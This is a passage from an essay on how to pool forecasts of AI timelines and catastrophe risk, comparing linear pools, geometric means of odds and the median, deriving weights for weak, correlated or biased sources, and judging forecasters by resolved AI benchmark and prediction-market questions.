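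For timelines, a linear pool, which averages the sources' curves, produces a curve that is too wide, a problem that *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses for forecast distributions in general. The pool's variance is the average variance of the sources plus the variance of their means. Suppose three sources have bell curves centred on 2030, 2036 and 2042, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. The pool's variance is 9 + 24 = 33, so its standard deviation is 5.7 years. A geometric pool, which averages the logarithms of the curves, produces a bell curve centred on 2036 with a standard deviation of 3 years.

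That is too narrow to be believable. It gives a 68% chance to the years from 2033 to 2039, although two of the three sources give those years only 16%. The linear pool gives them 33%. Three well-calibrated sources would rarely be so far apart, so the disagreement suggests that some of them are overconfident. The linear pool's extra width makes up for this, but only when the sources disagree. Jose and Grushka‐Cockayne, who tested pools on surveys of professional economic forecasters, note that a linear pool stays overconfident when its members are similar and overconfident.

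### For and against the geometric mean of odds

The theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds concerns new evidence. Suppose two sources give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and both then learn something that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Their odds triple, so their probabilities rise to 25% and 75%. The aggregator could pool the original probabilities and then update the result, or pool the probabilities after the sources have updated.

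| Formula | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 56% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 50% | 50% |

Statisticians call a pooling formula externally Bayesian if updating on shared evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating after. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) worked out which formulas qualify in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Dietrich and List warn that without this property, someone who controls when information comes out can steer the pooled result.

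Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the property is worth having. In their example, two equally expert people disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and a newspaper then reports that she did. The person who thought this likely now has the better record, so the two should no longer have equal weights. Under a theorem by Raiffa, the aggregator finds the new weights by multiplying each person's old weight by the probability that person gave to the evidence, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

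In the table's example, the two sources assigned the evidence probabilities in the ratio 1.2 to 2, so their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.375 and 0.625. The new linear pool is 0.375 × 25% + 0.625 × 75% = 56%, and the two orders now agree. The linear pool fails the test only if the aggregator keeps the weights fixed as evidence about the sources comes in.

Forecasting records favour pooling in log-odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula that adjusts the average log-odds with a single parameter. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts, it beat several widely used alternatives. Metaculus data also favour log-odds. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with newer forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, at 0.116, compared with 0.121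 for the median and 0.122 for the linear pool. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of formula. However, these pools usually had dozens of forecasters, and someone combining five published AI estimates has much less protection against a single bad number.

A simulation by a commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests why averaging log-odds works well. Each simulated expert observed the same process once, at a random time, and the aggregator didn't know who had looked last. Extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later and so knew more. Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, and it usually beat averaging probabilities. The argument fails if the extreme forecasts come from careless respondents.

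Neither average is right when the sources have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads and estimate a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. If both saw the same flip, 2/3 is correct. If they saw different flips, the correct estimate is 3/4, but any average of their two estimates is still 2/3.

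Extremizing is meant to correct for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above one, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for one model of how experts share information, that slight extremizing is more likely to help than to harm.

Extremizing is a poor default for AI forecasts. It assumes that the sources have separate evidence, but many of them draw on the same METR measurements. It also assumes that everyone started near 50%. If two experts started at 10% and separate evidence raised each of them to 25%, their combined evidence justifies 50%, but extremizing would push the pool below 25%. For a catastrophe that most people initially think unlikely, extremizing would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

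### For and against the median

As long as weak sources hold less than half of the weight, the median stays within the range of the other estimates, however absurd the weak ones are. This makes the median a sensible choice for large surveys in which some people misread the question.

The median depends only on the order of the estimates, so it ignores how far apart they are. If a well-informed source in a pool of five lowers its estimate from 5% to 0.01% while the others stay at 10%, the median remains 10%. When opinion is split, adding or removing one or two sources can move the median a long way. The median of 1%, 2%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 20%. Excluding the highest estimate lowers it to 11%, and excluding the next highest as well lowers it to 2%.

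### What one outlier does

Suppose four sources put the probability of some catastrophe at 10% and a fifth puts it at 0.01%. The log-odds are −2.197 for each of the four and −9.210 for the fifth. With equal weights, the average is −3.600, or odds of 0.0273 and a probability of 2.7%. The linear pool gives 8.0%.

| Share of the total weight for the 0.01% source | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
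|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (equal weighting) | 8.0% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 0 (exclusion) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Whether a weak source needs to be excluded depends on the pooling formula. An aggregator who uses the median doesn't have to decide whether the fifth source is any good. With the linear pool, excluding it changes the pooled risk by two percentage points. With the geometric mean of odds, excluding it nearly quadruples the pooled risk, and giving it even a twentieth of the weight lowers the result by more than a quarter compared with leaving it out.

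The difference grows as the outlier becomes more extreme. A source with a fifth of the weight can lower a linear pool by at most a fifth, even if its estimate is zero. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit. If the fifth source gives one in a million instead of 0.01%, the linear pool stays at 8.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.1%.

An estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, unless another estimate is exactly 100%, in which case the mean is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid both cases by allowing only probabilities above zero for every possible outcome. Some survey respondents do answer zero, though, and if an aggregator replaces those zeros with a small number, the result depends heavily on the number chosen. In the example, treating a zero as 0.1% gives a pool of 4.2%, and treating it as 0.001% gives 1.7%.

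The answer format can also produce very small numbers in AI surveys, such as the median of 1 in 15 million in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study of extinction risk. If four sources give 5% and a fifth gives 1 in 15 million, the linear pool is 4.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.35%. An aggregator who works in log-odds should check the lowest estimates for this kind of error before using them.

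High outliers have the opposite effect. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Similarly, if four sources put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%, the linear pool is 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%. When most of the probabilities in a pool are small, one careless high estimate can distort the linear pool, while the geometric mean of odds is vulnerable to a careless low estimate.

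Which of these errors is worse depends partly on how the pooled estimate will be used. The same post argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log-odds. If one expert puts a disaster at 1% and another at 0.0000001%, the chance that the first is right should matter more to a planner than exactly how small the second estimate is. A planner deciding how much to spend on prevention therefore has some reason to prefer the linear pool, provided that the high estimate comes from a competent source.

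### The best weights when errors are independent

So far the weak source's weight has been arbitrary. The best weight depends on what makes the source weak. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides the effects of aggregation into bias, information and noise. Noise is the easiest of the three to deal with.

Suppose each source's estimate is the right answer plus a random error that is zero on average, and that the errors are independent. The units are whatever the aggregator averages, for example years for dates or log-odds for probabilities. The median isn't an average, so the following results don't apply to it. If the error of source i has variance vᵢ, the variance of the pooled error is

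V = w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + … + wₙ²vₙ

Adding a little weight to source i raises the pooled variance V at the rate 2wᵢvᵢ. At the best weights, this rate is the same for every source, because otherwise the aggregator could lower V by moving a little weight from a source with a higher rate to one with a lower rate. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/vᵢ, which is above zero however large vᵢ is. So if the errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights exclude no source.

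Suppose two sources have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and so variances of 1 and 4. The weights that minimize the pooled variance are 0.8 and 0.2, which give 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. Excluding the weak source is worse, with a variance of 1, and weighting the two equally is worse still, with a variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25.

### If the only choice is full weight or none

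Aggregators often have no good basis for fractional weights, because estimating them from a few resolved questions adds error. They can still ask whether a source is good enough to include with equal weight.

Start with k sources that each have a variance of 1. Their plain average has a variance of 1/k. Adding a source of variance v and giving all k + 1 the same weight changes this to (k + v) / (k + 1)². The new source helps if

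(k + v) / (k + 1)² < 1/k

Multiplying out gives k² + kv < k² + 2k + 1, which simplifies to

v < 2 + 1/k

A source can be clearly worse than every other member of an equally weighted pool and still improve it. A source added to a single existing one helps if its variance is less than 3 times that of the existing one. The limit is 2.25 times with four existing sources and approaches 2 with many. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a source helps if its typical error is less than about 1.4 to 1.7 times that of the others, depending on how many there are.

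Giving full weight to a source that exceeds the limit can considerably increase the pooled variance. Adding a source with a standard deviation of 2 to four sources with a standard deviation of 1 raises the pooled variance from 0.25 to 0.32. If the added source has a standard deviation of 3, the pooled variance more than doubles, to 0.52.

The same algebra shows how much room for error there is in down-weighting. Give the new source r times the weight of each of the others. The pool improves if

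r < 2k / (kv − 1)

which is slightly more than 2/v when k is large. The best value of r is 1/v, so the aggregator can give a weak source up to about twice its ideal weight before exclusion becomes the better choice. For the source with a standard deviation of 2 and four good ones, the ideal relative weight is 0.25 and the limit is 0.53. An aggregator who is unsure how bad a source is can therefore pick a low weight and be fairly safe.

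The possible gain is small, however. At the ideal weight, this source lowers the pooled variance only from 0.25 to 0.235, which makes the typical error 3% smaller. Leaving out a weak source can save days of assessing its reliability, and it barely reduces accuracy when the pool already has four good ones. The gain from including it is larger when the pool is small or when the source has a different kind of error from the rest.

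### When errors are correlated

Sources that read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. Let two sources have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, with the first at least as good, so that s₁ ≤ s₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If the weaker source has weight w, the variance of the pooled error is

V = (1 − w)²s₁² + w²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρs₁s₂

At w = 0, a small increase in w changes V at the rate 2ρs₁s₂ − 2s₁². This is negative, so the weaker source helps, only if ρ is below s₁/s₂. At ρ = s₁/s₂ its best weight is zero, and above that its best weight is negative. The general formula for the best weight is

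w = (s₁² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

For standard deviations of 1 and 2, the threshold is a correlation of 0.5.

| Correlation | Best weight for the weaker source | Variance at the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

Suppose the better source knows everything the weaker one knows and more, and both use their information as well as possible. The weaker source's error is then the better source's error plus an unrelated extra error, and the correlation between the two sources' errors is exactly the threshold, s₁/s₂. So the right weight for a source that adds no information of its own is zero. This applies to a commentator who has read only the Metaculus forecast and reports a vaguer version of it, and to Ann when her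 estimate is combined with Carla's. Two equally good sources have a threshold of 1, so neither deserves zero weight unless they always make the same error. Overlap alone is a reason to reduce the weight of both, but not to exclude one.

A negative weight means that the aggregator should adjust the better source's forecast away from the weaker one's. Suppose the better source forecasts AGI in 2032, the weaker one forecasts 2040, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The best combination is 1.25 × 2032 − 0.25 × 2040 = 2030. The weaker source shares the better one's errors, but its errors are larger, so when it gives a later date, the better source's date is probably somewhat too late as well.

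Nobody knows the correlations between AI forecasters' errors well enough to use negative weights, and one based on a wrong guess could make the combined estimate much worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014), which studies when an average beats an individual judge, doesn't allow weights below zero. With that restriction, the best weight is zero whenever the correlation is above the threshold.

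The threshold also gets stricter as the pool improves, so a weak source that would have been useful as a second opinion may be useless as a fifth. For a pool of several sources, s₁ is the standard deviation of the pool's combined error. Four independent sources with a standard deviation of 1 have a combined standard deviation of 0.5, so a fifth source with a standard deviation of 2 deserves some weight only if the correlation between its error and the pool's is below 0.25.

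A poor source that errs differently from the others can also be more useful than a better one that errs the same way they do. Davis-Stober and colleagues found that a crowd is wisest when its members' judgments are as negatively correlated as possible. They compare this to an investment portfolio, where an asset that does well when the others do badly can be worth holding. Filtering by individual quality alone could therefore leave a pool of excellent forecasters who all make the same mistake.

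### When sources are biased

The average error of a source may also differ from zero. If source i has bias bᵢ, and the remaining random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the pool is

(w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ)² + w₁²v₁ + … + wₙ²vₙ

If all the sources have the same bias b, the first term is b² for any choice of weights, because the weights add up to one. Suppose every source is on average 5 years too late and also has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 6 years. The typical error (the root of the expected squared error) is then 7.8 years for one source, 5.4 years for an average of nine and just over 5 years for an average of a hundred. The random error in the average of a hundred has a standard deviation of only 0.6 years, and an aggregator could easily mistake this precision for accuracy.

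If only the new source is biased, its squared bias counts as extra variance. When the choice is between giving the source full weight and none, including it therefore helps if v + b² is less than 2 + 1/k. Here k is the number of existing sources, and v and b are the new source's variance and bias, in units where each existing source has a variance of 1.

Opposite biases can cancel. Suppose source A's dates for AGI are 3 years too early on average, with a random standard deviation of 2 years, and source B's are 6 years too late, with a standard deviation of 4. B is twice as bad in both bias and random error.

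| Weights for A and B | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3 years early | 3.6 years |
| 0 and 1 | 6 years late | 7.2 years |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.5 years late | 2.7 years |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | None | 1.9 years |

Adding a worse source to a better one, even at equal weights, can improve on the better one alone when the two err in opposite directions. This may be true of superforecasters and AI company leaders, who erred in opposite directions in Todd's comparison. Excluding either group would remove some of the correction for the other's error.

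Biases cancel in an average only if they point in opposite directions on the question at hand. That is hard to establish for AGI, because the direction of a forecast's error can be seen only after the event. The sources may also all be too late, or all too early, in which case the truth lies outside their range and no average with positive weights can reach it. An aggregator who suspects this has to look for a source that doesn't share the bias, or adjust the pooled figure directly and state the size of the adjustment.

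## Measuring how good a source is

The best weights depend on each source's variance and bias, which nobody has measured for forecasts of AGI or catastrophe. An aggregator can instead use proxies, such as a source's general forecasting record, its knowledge of AI, or the money its members had at stake. A proxy should affect the weights only if it has correlated with accuracy on AI questions that have since resolved. Enough of these questions now exist for a rough check.

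### Forecasting record and field knowledge

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on these questions. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public was far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

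On AI, however, the two groups differed. The table shows the probability that each gave to four results that AI systems then achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
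| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On these four questions, the experts' forecasts have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI. The two groups' equal overall accuracy may therefore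 come partly from errors that offset each other, and an aggregator who looks only at the overall score would miss that the experts were more accurate on AI.

Neither kind of forecaster did well against simple rules. The typical individual failed to beat a formula that assumed no change, or one that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend formula. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, a trend line takes almost no work to produce, and an aggregator could reasonably include one as a source and check what each human source adds to it.

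Studies in other fields suggest that expertise helps only when it is narrow. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked social scientists to forecast social trends and found them no more accurate on average than simple statistical models or a sample of 802 members of the public. The scientists did better on topics in their specialty, and when they used simple models and earlier data. This is a reason to check what the experts in AI surveys specialize in. LEAP, for example, counts economists and policy researchers as experts, and an economist's knowledge is more useful for forecasting employment than benchmark scores.

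AI researchers have a mixed record. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions after ChatGPT's release and judged that, on the whole, they were neither too early nor too late. The December 2024 round looks worse. Its median date for AI solving a maths problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

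The 28-year gap is weaker evidence against the forecast than it sounds. A median of 2054 is compatible with giving 2026, say, a 10% chance, and one event can't show whether that 10% was too low. Together, the two results mainly show that a good score on one batch of milestones didn't guarantee a good score on a harder one.

### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 against the results

Todd's October 2026 comparison ranked company leaders' forecasts as the most accurate and superforecasters' as the least. He had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts. Two were about FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with checkable answers) and LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems). He expected more progress on both than most of the panel did, but his forecasts were still far too low. Three of his forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and in the two that missed, he expected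 progress to be slower than it was.

He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what small gains on a benchmark mean. Measured in log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.7 and 0.8). By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

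In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast of FrontierMath performance at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. The 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gave a median that was far too high, and the actual result was below the range that held the middle half of their probability.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
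|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (median of Epoch AI's survey) | 40.7% |
| The same | 65.7% (Metaculus, 15 people) | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of LEAP) | 94% by September |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 14% (median LEAP expert) | At least 33% |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters, via Todd) | Reached in April |
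| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters, via Todd) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, via Todd) | $100 billion by July |

Most of the wrong forecasts underestimated progress, but the groups' accuracy doesn't follow a consistent ranking. Epoch AI's respondents were right about FrontierMath, but their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

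The LiveCodeBench Pro result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports a survey from November and December 2025. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model passed the experts' forecast for 2026 and equalled their forecast for 2030. A reader commented under the post that the hard set then had only 15 problems, so the experts' 14% forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two solved problems. The model solved five, so the forecast missed by about three problems.

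The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* was among the most aggressive forecasts of early 2025. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. But according to Todd, events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which made it one of the most accurate sources he scored. An aggregator who excluded outliers would have removed it.

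The leaders' record depends heavily on how one scores it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. Those errors in timing are small, but a strict yes-or-no rule counts every late event as a complete failure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) applies such a rule to prominent public predictions. Of the first five to settle, only the olympiad gold medal came true. The failures included an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and AI agents joining the workforce that year. The website deserves little weight as evidence, because it is anonymous and selects the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful. But a leader's date is clearly better treated as the early end of a range than as a median.

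### Money and market prices

The usual argument for giving prediction market prices extra weight is that traders lose money when they are wrong. The largest test so far is *The knowability of the future*, a 2026 preprint by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, which covers about one million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in twelve domains and over horizons from hours to years. According to Tabarrok's summary in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. Forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when information was scarce, but the study also found systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas.

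This is good news for aggregators who use such platforms, but it isn't a strong argument for real-money stakes. The broad pattern held across the platforms, including Manifold, where people trade with play money, and Metaculus, where forecasters stake only their reputation.

Calibration is also a poor measure of how informative a source is, as the earlier example of Ann, who always says 50%, showed. Decker (2026) makes this objection to the study in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* and uses Brier scores instead. He finds that markets beat the other forecasts in his comparison, except for sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. He finds no general tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate.

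That comparison is hard to interpret, because people may put more money into questions that are harder to forecast. Decker therefore looks at money that reaches a market by chance. Traders who win a bet on an election tend to spend much of their winnings on other markets they already use, such as weather or basketball. Since the outcome of an evenly priced bet is close to random, so is the extra money those other markets receive. It had no effect on prices in the short run, and therefore none on accuracy. Decker acknowledges that the prospect of a large market may still attract better forecasting, but these results don't support weighting AI markets by trading volume.

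Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration separately by subject and time horizon, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He fits an equation that relates the price p to the true probability P of the event:

log-odds of P = a + b × log-odds of p

If a is zero and b is one, prices are calibrated. If b is above one, prices are too close to 50%. On average, b is 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes and 1.32 more than a month before. For political contracts, b is 1.83 a week before closing, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

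Le has no category for AI. On Polymarket, he puts technology launches in a leftover group that he doesn't analyse, which holds 42.5% of the markets. An aggregator could borrow a correction from another subject, but the result depends on which one. The table shows the results for a 20-cent contract on an AI milestone, using Le's values of b for Kalshi contracts more than a month from closing and assuming that a is zero.

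| Subject that supplies the correction | b | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 8% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 8% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 21% |

Le's model did poorly when he tested whether it could predict the values for a subject it hadn't seen. The "more than a month" category also combines contracts that close in six weeks with any that close in six years. It's probably best to take the price of a long-dated AI contract at face value, after allowing for interest, and to try the corrections as a sensitivity analysis. Larger trades aren't more reliable either. In Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts were priced further from calibration than single-contract trades, with b at 1.74 compared with 1.19.

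The most direct evidence on how incentives affect AI forecasts comes from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered prize money. According to an analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, in research publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. The prizes evidently didn't remove these shared errors. Earlier analyses had found that Metaculus forecasts about AI were better than chance but worse than the site's average for all questions.

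Incentives may predict the direction of an error better than its size, as the company leaders' slight overestimate in Todd's comparison suggests.

### Questions that resolve early

Many AI forecasts ask whether something will happen by a certain date. These questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Scoring each question as soon as it resolves makes cautious forecasters look worse than they are.

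Suppose 100 questions ask whether various AI milestones will happen from 2026 through 2030. Each milestone has a 40% chance of happening, spread evenly over the period. One forecaster says 40% every time, which is exactly right, and another says 80%. After a year, about eight milestones have happened and no question has resolved "no".

| When the scoring takes place | Questions with answers | Brier score for saying 40% | Brier score for saying 80% |
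|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 8 yes, 0 no | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| End of 2030 | 40 yes, 60 no | 0.24 | 0.40 |

After one year, the worse forecaster appears nearly perfect, so an aggregator who set weights then would give that forecaster most of the weight.

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 such events with a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. Whenever he scored the forecasts before the last scheduled date, they seemed too low. The effect also appears in real forecasts. Of 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus in August 2024, only 35 had resolved early, with their deadlines still in the future. Including them raised the measured frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record. Such questions are probably more common among AI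 forecasts than on the site as a whole, because so many AI forecasts concern the arrival of a milestone.

One remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date hasn't passed, even when its answer is known. A better remedy for future forecasts, which Lehmann prefers, is to collect a probability for each year. In the example, the good forecaster would have said 8% by the end of 2026 and the other 16%. All 100 questions can then count after one year, 92 of them as "no". The good forecaster is again slightly ahead, with a score of 0.074 against 0.080.

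The same problem affects the maths forecasts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025 on the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Todd put the probability of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". The solution of September 2026, if it holds up, came about 15 months before that deadline. Without it, nobody could have scored the forecast yet, and Todd's 7% would still look reasonable.

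Todd's comparison as a whole has a milder form of this bias, because he published it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. By October, a forecast for December can already have been proved too low, but not too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. The misses he lists are real, since a best score can't fall, but repeating the comparison in January would be fairer to people who expected slower progress. The questions that closed at the end of 2025 give a more mixed picture, with two benchmark medians well below the result, one about right, and the Metaculus forecast well above.

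The olympiad question from the 2022 tournament is another example. It asked for the year in which AI would win a gold medal, so it resolved because the event happened. Without it, the superforecasters averaged 12% on the remaining three results and the experts 30%, so the experts still lead by a similar ratio.

### Few questions, and linked ones

One cause can decide many questions at once. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gives the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races and Polymarket 0.101. Both scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was not finished.

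The superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in the Democratic candidates in four races, and all four won.

| Race won by the Democrat | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |

These four races account for about four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead. If the Republicans had won them and nothing else had changed, Polymarket would have been ahead by about 0.024, which is more than the superforecasters' actual lead. Votes in different states tend to swing together, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The superforecasters may well have had better information, but simply leaning towards the Democrats would also have scored well on a good night for the party.

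The four AI results from the 2022 tournament can be read in the same way. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their probabilities, which is about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. Under Raiffa's rule from the last section, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' would then rise about 65-fold. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably lies behind all four results. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio of the average probabilities, about 2.5 to 1, is a better guide. The right ratio is somewhere between the two, and closer to 2.5 to 1.

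It takes many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better, even when the questions are independent. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.015 on average, and the difference between the two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across questions. The average difference is then two standard errors from zero only after (2 × 0.1 / 0.015)² questions, or about 180. No public source has that many resolved forecasts on AI milestones alone.

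A correct ranking of sources can be out of date a year later, so an aggregator should record when the scored forecasts were made. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters beat AI forecasting programs in a Metaculus contest by 20 points, a statistically significant margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The variation between questions was so large that equally good teams would show a gap of at least that size 93.5% of the time.

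Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a score of 0.025 for Polymarket prices a day before resolution, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for Metaculus overall and 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters on geopolitical questions, but warns that the questions differ greatly in difficulty. On events that happen 2% of the time, someone who always says 2% scores 0.02 without knowing anything about the individual events. The aggregator should compare sources only on questions they all answered at about the same time. LEAP makes this possible for its experts, superforecasters and members of the public, but few other AI sources share enough questions.

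A score also deserves more trust when it comes from someone with no stake in the result. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports a calibration error below one percentage point over 1,141 of Hypermind's own markets. That may be right, but firms have little reason to publish unfavorable comparisons.

### When the surprises all point the same way

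A forecaster who is always optimistic does well whenever progress is faster than expected, so the aggregator needs a way to distinguish optimism from insight. Suppose Dan gives every AI milestone a 70% chance. Eva is too cautious, but she can tell the milestones apart, giving 50% to those that later happen and 20% to those that don't.

| | Brier score when 8 of 10 milestones happen | Brier score when 3 of 10 happen |
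|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Eva | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Dan beats Eva in the fast period despite having no insight, then does much worse than her when progress slows. The aggregator can see the difference between them even in the fast period by comparing each forecaster's average probability for milestones that happened with the average for those that didn't. Eva's gap is 30 percentage points and Dan's is zero. Once the aggregator knows Eva is too cautious, it can easily correct her forecasts, for example by raising all her log-odds by the same amount, but no adjustment can extract insight from Dan's.

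This check requires some milestones that didn't happen. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament all happened, so they don't help us tell a Dan from an Eva. On some other questions, optimism turned out to be wrong. The 15 Metaculus forecasters expected too much progress on FrontierMath in 2025, and forecasters in the prize tournament overestimated growth in computing power. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A source that predicted both the fast gains on benchmarks and the slow economic effects has shown more skill than one that was bullish about everything.

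Some individuals' forecasts are specific enough to check against outcomes. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an AI researcher reviews predictions for the year at its midpoint. Solving the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad was at the low end of the predictions, and several AI systems solved it in July, earning perfect scores. The researcher counts another prediction as clearly not met yet. A list of both hits and misses is a better basis for weighting a source than a famous correct guess.

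### From scored questions to unscored ones

The questions an aggregator cares about most take decades to resolve or concern human extinction, which would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Weighting sources by their short-run accuracy helps with these questions only if short-run skill carries over to them.

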